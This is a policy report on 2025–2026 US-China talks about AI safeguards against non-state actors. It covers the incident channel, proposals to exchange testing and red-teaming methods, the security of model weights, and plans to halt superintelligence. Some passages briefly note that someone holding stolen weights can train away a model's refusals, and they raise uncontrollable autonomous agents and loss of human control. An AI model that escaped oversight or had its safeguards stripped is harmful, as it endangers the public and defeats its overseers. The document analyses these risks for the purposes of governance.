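# A US-China framework on AI safeguards to keep advanced models out of the wrong hands

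## What the United States and China have agreed on AI safeguards

The proposed US-China framework on artificial intelligence (AI) safeguards would have the two governments keep the most capable AI models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced the idea in May 2026, while President Donald Trump was in Beijing to meet President Xi Jinping. The two governments have since held a round of talks on AI, promised more, and agreed to set up a line for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither appears to have published anything on how to keep a model out of the wrong hands.

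### Models and their weights

The AI models at issue are computer programs that learn from examples. A developer starts with a network of simple calculations, feeds it an enormous amount of text, code and images, and uses software to repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the network until its outputs come close to what the developer wants. Those numbers are the model's *weights*. A large model has many billions of them, which together hold everything it has learned. They are stored in files that a person can copy like any others.

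An *advanced model*, or frontier model, is among the most capable available at the time, so the label applies to different models every few months. In May 2026, officials feared that criminal or terrorist groups would use Mythos, an advanced model from the US company Anthropic, to disrupt markets and the financial system. Mythos had exposed major security holes in software, and banks and other companies were making urgent repairs, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026).

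Most people who use an advanced model don't have its weights. They send requests to the company's computers, which run the model and return only the answer. The company can therefore refuse a request, keep a record of it, limit how much a customer uses the model, or close the account. It can also block a new kind of misuse soon after discovering it.

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it as often as they like with nobody monitoring them. They can also train it further, which may remove the refusals that the developer built in. The developer cannot recall a copy. The main remaining obstacle is computing power, because the largest models need many specialised chips. Few gangs own these, although a group with money may be able to rent them.

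A forbidden user can get at a model's abilities in several ways. *Theft* means taking the weights or other protected parts of the model without the owner's permission, by breaking into a network or through an insider. *Diversion* means that a legitimate customer or partner passes the model, access to it, or the computing power to run it to someone who isn't allowed to have it. *Distillation* means training a new model on another model's answers so that it picks up some of that model's abilities. This doesn't require access to the original weights and may require only ordinary customer accounts. In an *open-weight* release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, so a forbidden user can get them without theft.

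Bessent's aim in May concerned *non-state actors*, people or groups who do not act for a government. Washington has a separate complaint about China itself. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), a White House memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

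### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) carried the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Yang Tao, then head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, a technology official at the National Security Council. The Chinese delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator.

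Each side described how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. China asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Both sides reaffirmed what their leaders had agreed earlier in San Francisco. The ministry listed no other commitments by either side, and nothing about who should be able to obtain a model.

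In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Tsinghua University, Beijing), Sun (2026) credits the Geneva meeting with making AI a standing item in talks between the governments. That seems to overstate the meeting's effect, because the next round came more than two years later. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) described that round in advance as the first AI dialogue of the Trump administration.

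In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, describes the pledge as the forerunner of what Trump and Xi discussed two years later. The pledge covers only the use of nuclear weapons and restrains only the two governments' own armed forces, so it does nothing to stop a third party from getting hold of an AI model.

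### Beijing, May 2026

The aim of stopping non-state actors was first recorded on 14 May 2026, in an interview Bessent gave to CNBC during the Beijing summit. Lawder reported that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would draw up a protocol on best practices to stop malicious non-state actors from misusing the most capable models. The wording about a protocol is Lawder's paraphrase, and the term could mean a binding annex to a treaty or a shared list of tips. The report does not say what the practices would be or whether either side would owe the other anything for ignoring them.

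Bessent's remarks fit rather awkwardly with a negotiated text. He said that the government would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the models and then take those out to the world. He also said that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and he doubted there would be any talks if China were leading. On this account, China would be accepting American practices. Beijing has not described the plan that way in its public statements.

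China's confirmation came five days later, on 19 May, and gave much less detail. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, told a press briefing that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that he added that the two leading AI powers should work together on developing and governing the technology. The report does not mention a protocol, best practices or non-state actors, so the two accounts from May overlap only on an intention to talk.

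The White House's written summary of the summit, *Fact Sheet* (2026), opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Four months later, both governments repeated the phrase about strategic stability, and by then the principles also included "respect".

### The September talks

Talks on AI itself began when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. The two men already led their countries' trade negotiations, and AI became part of the round held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first dialogue on AI had taken place under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the 2024 meeting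 on AI in Geneva. A finance minister and a vice premier have more authority than those officials did. The drawback is that the people discussing AI safety must now also handle disputes over tariffs and chips.

Bessent told reporters that the United States had used that meeting to suggest a joint "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to El Balad's *البيت الأبيض يعلن عن قرار عاجل بشان العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*. China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues related to AI.

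The presidents did not sound ready to sign much. Trump wrote on social media before the summit that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Xi said at the White House on 24 September that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks. Xi also told Trump that the two sides could together guard against "the misuse or malicious use of AI". Of Xi's reported remarks, this one is closest to the aim Bessent announced in May, although malicious users can also be governments.

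### The two September texts

The White House published its summary of the summit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House sentences in the same words.

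| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
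| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The most visible difference between the American and Chinese texts is the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" for AI of every kind because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The channel is for AI incidents in general, but researchers normally reserve "super intelligence" for machines far more able than people, so readers of the American text might think it is for emergencies involving systems that do not exist yet. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry had expressed respect for the American change of name, according to Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*, a report from Singapore, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

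The wording "by November" allows an exchange at any time up to November, whereas "in November" fixes the month. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports a third version, from China's commerce ministry, which said on 28 September that the next dialogue would take place before the end of November. In the same statement, the ministry named He and Bessent as the leaders of the dialogue and counted the September meeting as its first session. Some press reports called the November talks the first. The word "next", which appears in both governments' texts, supports the ministry's count.

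In both passages, the governments agree to exchange views and set up a channel. Unlike Bessent's announcement in May, the text that both governments published leaves out the Beijing summit's one concrete aim on AI. Neither quoted passage contains the words "non-state actors", "protocol" or "best practices", or anything about theft, access or the security of weights.

Bessent still mentioned it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he said later discussions could take up protocols for responding to critical threats, such as autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Between the May report and late September, the protocol went from something the two sides "will" set up to something they "could" discuss. The public record does not show why. Perhaps China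 declined to put the protocol in writing, or perhaps the negotiators ran out of time before a summit that was mostly about trade.

The channel is the firmer of the two commitments, but it too lacks details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what kind of notice each side would give. The September wording does not define "incident," which leaves open whether Washington would have to tell Beijing if thieves copied the weights of an American model. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

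### Bessent's speech of 10 November

On 10 November, a week before he travelled to China for the next summit, Bessent returned to the subject in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he argued for cooperating on risks while continuing to compete. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems.

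This speech mentioned "best practices" again, but in a different context. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange them for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), another report of the speech on ChinaTechNews.com. Testing before release can serve the May aim, because a developer has a reason to restrict a model if a test shows that it would help an amateur build a weapon. But testing does not secure the weights afterwards, and the two countries could agree on every method of testing and still disagree on whether anyone has a duty to prevent theft.

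The channel was still being set up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Bessent as saying that the two countries were establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

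### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC from Washington that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. His wording, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, leaves the scope uncertain. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and at another that no *major* military operation should begin without a human being involved. A drone's choice of target would fall under the first version but might not fall under the second.

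VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting was more cautious than Bessent's. The ministry said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems. This does not contradict Bessent, but it means the military part of the agreement rests on one American official's recollection, given on television.

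It is also unclear how much a human has to do. The administration has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation at the start or would have to confirm each strike, a question raised by Centrum.cz. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA he worries that with loose limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would still be formally involved in such a case.

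The Shenzhen understanding is broader and much vaguer than the 2024 nuclear pledge. Like that pledge, it is about how states use AI they already have. It should not count as progress on keeping models from non-state actors, even though both subjects are called AI safeguards.

By the end of November, the dialogue and the incident channel were the only undertakings since the Beijing summit that appeared in texts both governments had published. The protocol against non-state actors, the exchange of testing practices and the rule on military decisions all depended on Bessent's remarks to audiences in the United States. Those remarks carry some weight because he leads the American side of the talks, but they do not bind China, and a later Treasury secretary could drop them without withdrawing from any agreement.

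### The November session and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and that preparations were under way within the trade mechanism. No other report reviewed here gives that date. On 24 November, Caixin published Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a caption that still gave only November as the date of the next dialogue. As of early December, there was no public report that the session had taken place and no announcement that it had been postponed.

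Washington may count the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen as the "next exchange", as The Korea Times did when the White House text came out in September. On that reading, the two sides met the deadline on 19 November. But the Taiwanese report and the Caixin caption both point to a separate session between the negotiating teams, and the Caixin piece appeared five days after the presidents met. If the teams did not meet, the dialogue has had one session, in September, and the two sides have yet to begin exchanging testing practices.

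The presidents are due to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Tensions have risen since Shenzhen. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that US departments warned American firms on 30 November of growing risks in China, and that China's commerce ministry accused Washington on 1 December of smearing the country. China also objects to new American limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

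The Miami meeting is expected to focus mostly on trade. It appears set to take up the tariff cuts left unfinished in Shenzhen and the future of the trade truce, AsiaOne reported. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Washington complains that China has not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. None of these reports lists AI as an item for the two presidents in Miami.

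## The view that the two governments should only exchange methods

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary from the summer, proposes that specialists from both governments meet regularly to tell each other how they find and reduce dangers in AI models. The governments would not bargain or owe each other anything, and neither would make its own precautions wait for the other's. Bessent described something similar in November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models.

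### Parallel measures

The case for exchanging methods starts from the fact that a badly protected model endangers people outside the country that built it. A gang that gets help from a Chinese model can attack an American hospital as easily as a Chinese one. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), written the week before the summit, cites a risk evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused bioweapons requests less reliably than American models did. It also cites the academics S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who argue that a cyberattack that stopped much of China's manufacturing would hurt the whole world much as the COVID pandemic did. If the United States gains from better safeguards in China, it has a reason to share some methods even when it gets nothing back.

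MacCarthy and Schonander take the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank. Under this arrangement, each government adopts a test or safeguard because it wants the protection. If China later dropped one, the United States would have no reason to drop its own, because it never adopted it as a concession. Parallel measures also avoid most of what makes arms control slow, because nobody has to count or inspect anything or decide how to punish cheating.

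MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons. In their reading, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already thought the restraint was a good idea. The statement is therefore a fair example of how an understanding could come about without a deal, but a weaker example of what such an understanding could achieve, because on this reading neither government had to change what it was doing.

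Parallel measures should work best where a government wants to protect models but does not know how. They do little when a government or company has that knowledge but finds protection too expensive.

### What the two sides would tell each other

The agenda follows a suggestion by the AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer that the talks cover two topics: a shared understanding of the risks, and best practices for reducing them.

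For the first topic, the two sides would compare lists of risks. MacCarthy and Schonander would start with three: models that help people carry out cyberattacks, models that make it easier to create or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and models whose mistakes, such as invented facts or faulty code, could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. China already has an official list. In September 2025 its cybersecurity standards committee issued a second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which covers and grades the risks of misuse in cyber operations and weapons and of loss of human control, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

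Most of the exchange would concern testing before release. In a typical test, a developer gives the model dangerous tasks and checks how much useful help it provides. In adversarial testing, or *red teaming*, testers act as attackers and try to trick the model into doing what it should refuse. Testers who find a new trick can save others a lot of work by describing it.

The second topic is what developers do about the dangers they find. They can train a model to do what its users intend, which researchers call *alignment*. They can also keep it inside a closed environment and harden the systems around it against attack. The specialists would update each other at every meeting, and perhaps between meetings when something urgent happened.

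Little of this agenda concerns who gets hold of a model. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wanted the governments to agree on red lines that would cover model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this is more than anyone can reasonably expect from the next phase. But the format would still allow a session on protecting model weights, which would bring the talks much closer to the aim Bessent set out in May.

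### What they would leave out

MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude three subjects from these talks: American limits on selling advanced chips to China, China's policy of publishing model weights, and Chinese access to American models.

Keeping chip limits out of the safety talks is meant to let people with opposite views on the limits support the talks. Someone who wants much tighter limits can still favour an exchange on safety, provided that nobody uses it to trade the limits away. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants the tightest limits possible, agrees that the talks should not cover them, though he hopes the talks will place some constraints on China's AI development. The separation also protects China. MacCarthy and Schonander say that Washington should not use the safety talks to hold back what Chinese models can do, as the chip limits are meant to.

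Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to change that as an indirect way of restraining its industry. Such pressure would also fit poorly with Washington's own AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encourages open models. MacCarthy and Schonander would still let the specialists discuss how to make safeguards survive in a model that anyone can download and alter, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem.

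Access to American models became contentious in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let chosen organisations use the model to repair their own systems, and by July it had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to both Mythos and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. By mid-July it had lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but still reserved the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they leave it out of their proposal because it is, in Triolo's phrase, "politically radioactive" in Washington.

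The September exchange took place inside the trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also reported, and this has already made the separation harder. An agenda can keep the subjects apart within the same talks, but a negotiator who wants a concession on chips can now cancel the AI session without walking out of the trade talks.

### What former negotiators think could work

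In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Jay Kimmel published an expert poll in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, did the research at GovAI, a centre that studies AI governance. He polled one group that had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and another that takes part in unofficial, or *Track II*, talks between experts on AI safety.

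Each person rated twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety, scoring them from 1 to 5, first for feasibility and then for value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress on the topic, and value meant how important the topic is for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these issues was valuable, but the former negotiators rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the presidents had already made a statement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic.

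Risks from non-state actors did not exceed 50% with the former negotiators, but they were among the four leading topics on feasibility and value combined. Kimmel lists these topics as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks specific to non-state actors; and nuclear risk, though the order may not be a ranking. He thinks the first three belong together because specialists can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align. That supports Bessent's choice of subject in May, though more as a topic worth trying than as one likely to succeed.

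The poll does not support a much stronger conclusion than that. Kimmel does not say how many people were in either of his two groups, so one or two answers might separate a topic above 50% from one below it. He also does not explain how he converted scores from 1 to 5 into percentages. If 50% is the middle of the scale, a topic "above 50%" may have received only a lukewarm score. Members of the first group qualified by working on dialogues under American presidents, so most of them probably represented the American side, which makes their scores a poor guide to what Beijing would accept.

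The poll does show that people who have done this before are more pessimistic than people who haven't. They have reason to be, since China suspended a series of talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. A modest exchange of methods would be no harder to suspend.

The negotiators' second topic also conflicts with the Brookings exclusions. Washington does not want Chinese institutions to use the American models that are best at finding security flaws in software. The United States could share the flaws and their fixes without sharing the model, but that would tell a rival's security services about weaknesses that many organisations hadn't yet patched.

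### Who would have to be in the room

MacCarthy and Schonander blame the disappointing 2024 Geneva meeting on mismatched delegations. They say Chhabra and Center led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. Asia Society says instead that diplomats and National Security Council generalists ran the channel, and that both countries lacked technical staff with authority over advanced models.

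China's delegation included officials from technical ministries, so the Brookings account seems slightly oversimplified. But those officials may never have tested a model. By either account, the Geneva meeting did not bring together two teams of testers who could compare their work.

Sending better delegations is hard because, in both governments, the people who know how to test advanced models are often not the people with power. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

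The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but those agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release. Its political standing is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluation reports.

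China has no equivalent agency. Its nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that does not test models itself, although several members do. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but lacks the rank to direct the key domestic ministries and security bodies. One capable member of the network, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make including it awkward.

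There were rumours in the summer that China might send Cai Qi, who is in effect Xi's chief of staff, but He Lifeng led the Chinese side opposite Bessent. Neither He Lifeng nor Bessent leads an organisation that tests models, and Bessent's small staff would have to coordinate the many American agencies that want to take part.

A useful American delegation would therefore need CAISI and probably the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which has been checking Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers with the national laboratories since April 2024. The Chinese team would need people from the CnAISDA laboratories that run tests. Kimmel also wants the governments to consult companies and outside scientists, starting with a public call for comments like the one the US government issued on its trade board with China.

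Even the right specialists might not be free to say much. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models with a classified benchmark, and the Energy Department's nuclear evaluations take place in a Top Secret environment. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject to start with, since neither side wants those abilities to reach third parties. It considers cyber especially sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. That seems right politically, but in both fields the most important American tests are secret, so the specialists could describe how they organise the work but little of its content.

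### The locks on nuclear weapons

Teaching a rival to protect its systems may also strengthen the rival. American officials faced this problem during the Cold War with *permissive action links*, locks designed to stop anyone, including a soldier who seizes a nuclear weapon or a thief who steals one, from setting it off without authorisation.

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) draws on Jeffrey Ding's study of such transfers, *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), to explain why the Americans could do this. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

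They did not offer the same help to everyone. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, says that a lack of earlier contact between specialists hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. American policymakers also feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it would keep them closer to launch, which would increase the overall danger.

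The first of these findings supports the Brookings case, because it suggests that dull meetings between specialists become useful years later, when there is something worth sharing. The second is a warning about AI. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. If Chinese models become more reliable, the Chinese military may use them in systems where it would not have trusted them before.

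Weapon locks also differ from AI safeguards in two ways. Some methods for making a model safer also make it more useful, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. A lock also stays on a stolen weapon, but someone who steals a model's weights may be able to remove its refusals. Hardware that lets a model run only on approved machines would be a closer equivalent. Bucknall and colleagues mention proposals for security hardware that protects weights from unauthorised access, but any joint work on hardware brings the two sides closer to revealing the chip designs they most want to hide.

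A more recent precedent involves the same two countries and the same kind of enemy. Between 2014 and 2020, Stanford University ran technical projects with Chinese nuclear experts. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) lists better security against terrorist threats among the main topics. The two governments also opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed the official work, though experts from both countries met unofficially at the centre as recently as July 2026.

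This is about the closest historical precedent for the Brookings proposal. Specialists compared ways to keep dangerous material from terrorists, with no treaty to negotiate. The precedent shows that the two governments can start such an exchange and even construct a building for it, but also that the official side can stop when relations worsen, even if terrorists still threaten both countries.

### Which methods reveal least

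How much a rival gains depends on what the specialists hand over. RAND describes three ways in which a safety method can improve a model. Some methods serve both purposes directly. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, can teach it to refuse dangerous requests or to follow the Communist Party's line. Others need a little adaptation, as when a developer uses a test of cyberattack skills to train those skills. Research into how models work inside has also occasionally given engineers ideas for more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese companies that are short of advanced chips.

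Chinese researchers would probably work out most of these things themselves. RAND concedes this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter a great deal if progress speeds up.

Bucknall and colleagues assessed whether cooperation in each of four areas of technical safety work would push forward the most advanced models in general, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They judged that cooperation would be easier on shared protocols and verification research than on shared infrastructure and model evaluation. These judgements rest on reasoning, and nobody seems to have measured how much a rival learns from, say, a shared test.

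The table roughly ranks the main items of an exchange from least to most revealing, based on the reasoning of RAND and of Bucknall and colleagues.

| What one side shares | What the other side could gain |
|---|---|
| Risk lists, definitions of incidents, procedures for managing risk | Very little technical knowledge |
| General standards for protecting weights | Little, unless the details point to weak spots in existing defences |
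| Software for running tests | Some help with ordinary development |
| Training methods that make models safer | Methods that may also make models more useful |
| Test tasks on cyberattacks or weapons | A target to train towards, and hints about national defences |
| Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance | A direct improvement in its own models |

The last row covers *elicitation*, which means getting the best performance out of a model. Testers have to do this to find out how dangerous the model could be, and the same techniques work for its developer. Telling a model to think step by step once produced large gains on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products.

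This is awkward for MacCarthy and Schonander, who put testing and red teaming at the centre of the exchange. Those subjects belong to the area that Bucknall and colleagues find harder, and some of the most useful material is near the bottom of the table. The specialists could avoid part of the problem by sharing their test procedures but not the tasks. They could explain how long testers work on a model, how much access they get, and what results would lead them to advise against release. A Chinese laboratory could build a decent testing programme from that without receiving any questions about pathogens. However, writing its own questions would take time, and the two sides could not be sure that their tests measured the same thing.

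Protecting weights, the subject closest to Bessent's original aim, is fairly well suited to an exchange of methods. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for securing weights, including ways for an outsider to confirm that a company protects its weights adequately without seeing them. They compare this to international standards for encryption, which countries developed together while each built its own secure systems. For example, a standard could require a company to limit who can copy the files and to watch for large transfers, without anyone describing a particular company's network.

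Better protection in China would keep out American spies as well as criminals, and some Americans may count that as a loss. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the dialogue in July partly as a way to learn what is going wrong in Chinese AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her asking whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This public remark gives Chinese officials a good reason to discuss standards in general terms and not describe their own defences.

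## The view that they should make written commitments

A company can ignore good advice about protecting model weights, and may have commercial reasons to. Strong protection costs money and slows the company's own researchers, while much of the damage from a theft would fall on hospitals and banks that had no say in the decision. Supporters of written commitments think exchanging methods does not solve this problem, because it gives a company that already knows how to protect its model no new reason to pay for protection. They can also point to the 2024 nuclear statement, which MacCarthy and Schonander read as only recording a restraint that both governments already favoured.

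Expert exchanges are also too slow to respond to a theft. Specialists who meet a few times a year can compare defences, but an insider who copies a model's weights on a Saturday night could sell them by Monday. For one government to warn the other in time, they must agree in writing beforehand which events require a warning and who contacts whom, though the agreement need not be a treaty.

Some of the companies have asked for more than talks, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports two of their appeals. On 23 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then build a global alert system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared incident reporting.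 Amodei puts the alert system last, but Washington and Beijing have started with it, presumably because it requires the least of them.

### From a warning line to a halt

The idea of an emergency line for AI is older than the September texts. Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting one at a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body to run such a line. The two sides would first agree on what counts as an AI incident, then write procedures for notifying each other. They would meet after an incident to review it, and share information routinely between incidents.

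Paul Triolo's "crisis management mechanism" goes further because it includes red lines on model theft and on use by third parties. A red line is a stronger promise than a warning because it rules something out. But a red line on "model theft" could mean that neither government steals the other's models, or that each stops thieves on its own territory. The first would restrain both governments' spies, which neither government is likely to welcome. The second is closer to Bessent's aim in May, but it would require each government to police its own citizens partly for the benefit of the other's companies.

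The most ambitious proposals would limit AI development itself. Plan A, published in mid-2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks it would otherwise arrive in 2030. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two governments would trace almost all advanced chips and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. In *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips.

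Under Plan A, companies would open their research, so that each country's regulator could see what the other allowed and negotiate until the rules matched. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that competitors could quickly copy any advance, which would make racing ahead less profitable. But *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that the weights would stay locked away, even from researchers. This would protect finished models, but the published research would also help outsiders train their own. Keeping advanced models from criminals would then depend heavily on keeping chips from them.

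Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction, drafted a stricter agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have a US-China council lead a worldwide coalition. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

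These limits would mainly stop people from making more dangerous models. They would do less about a copy of an existing model, which a thief could run unmonitored if it fitted on a small enough group of chips. Scher and colleagues say a halt would reduce misuse as well as the risk of losing control, but admit that the political will for it does not exist.

Beijing seems unlikely to sign either plan soon. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

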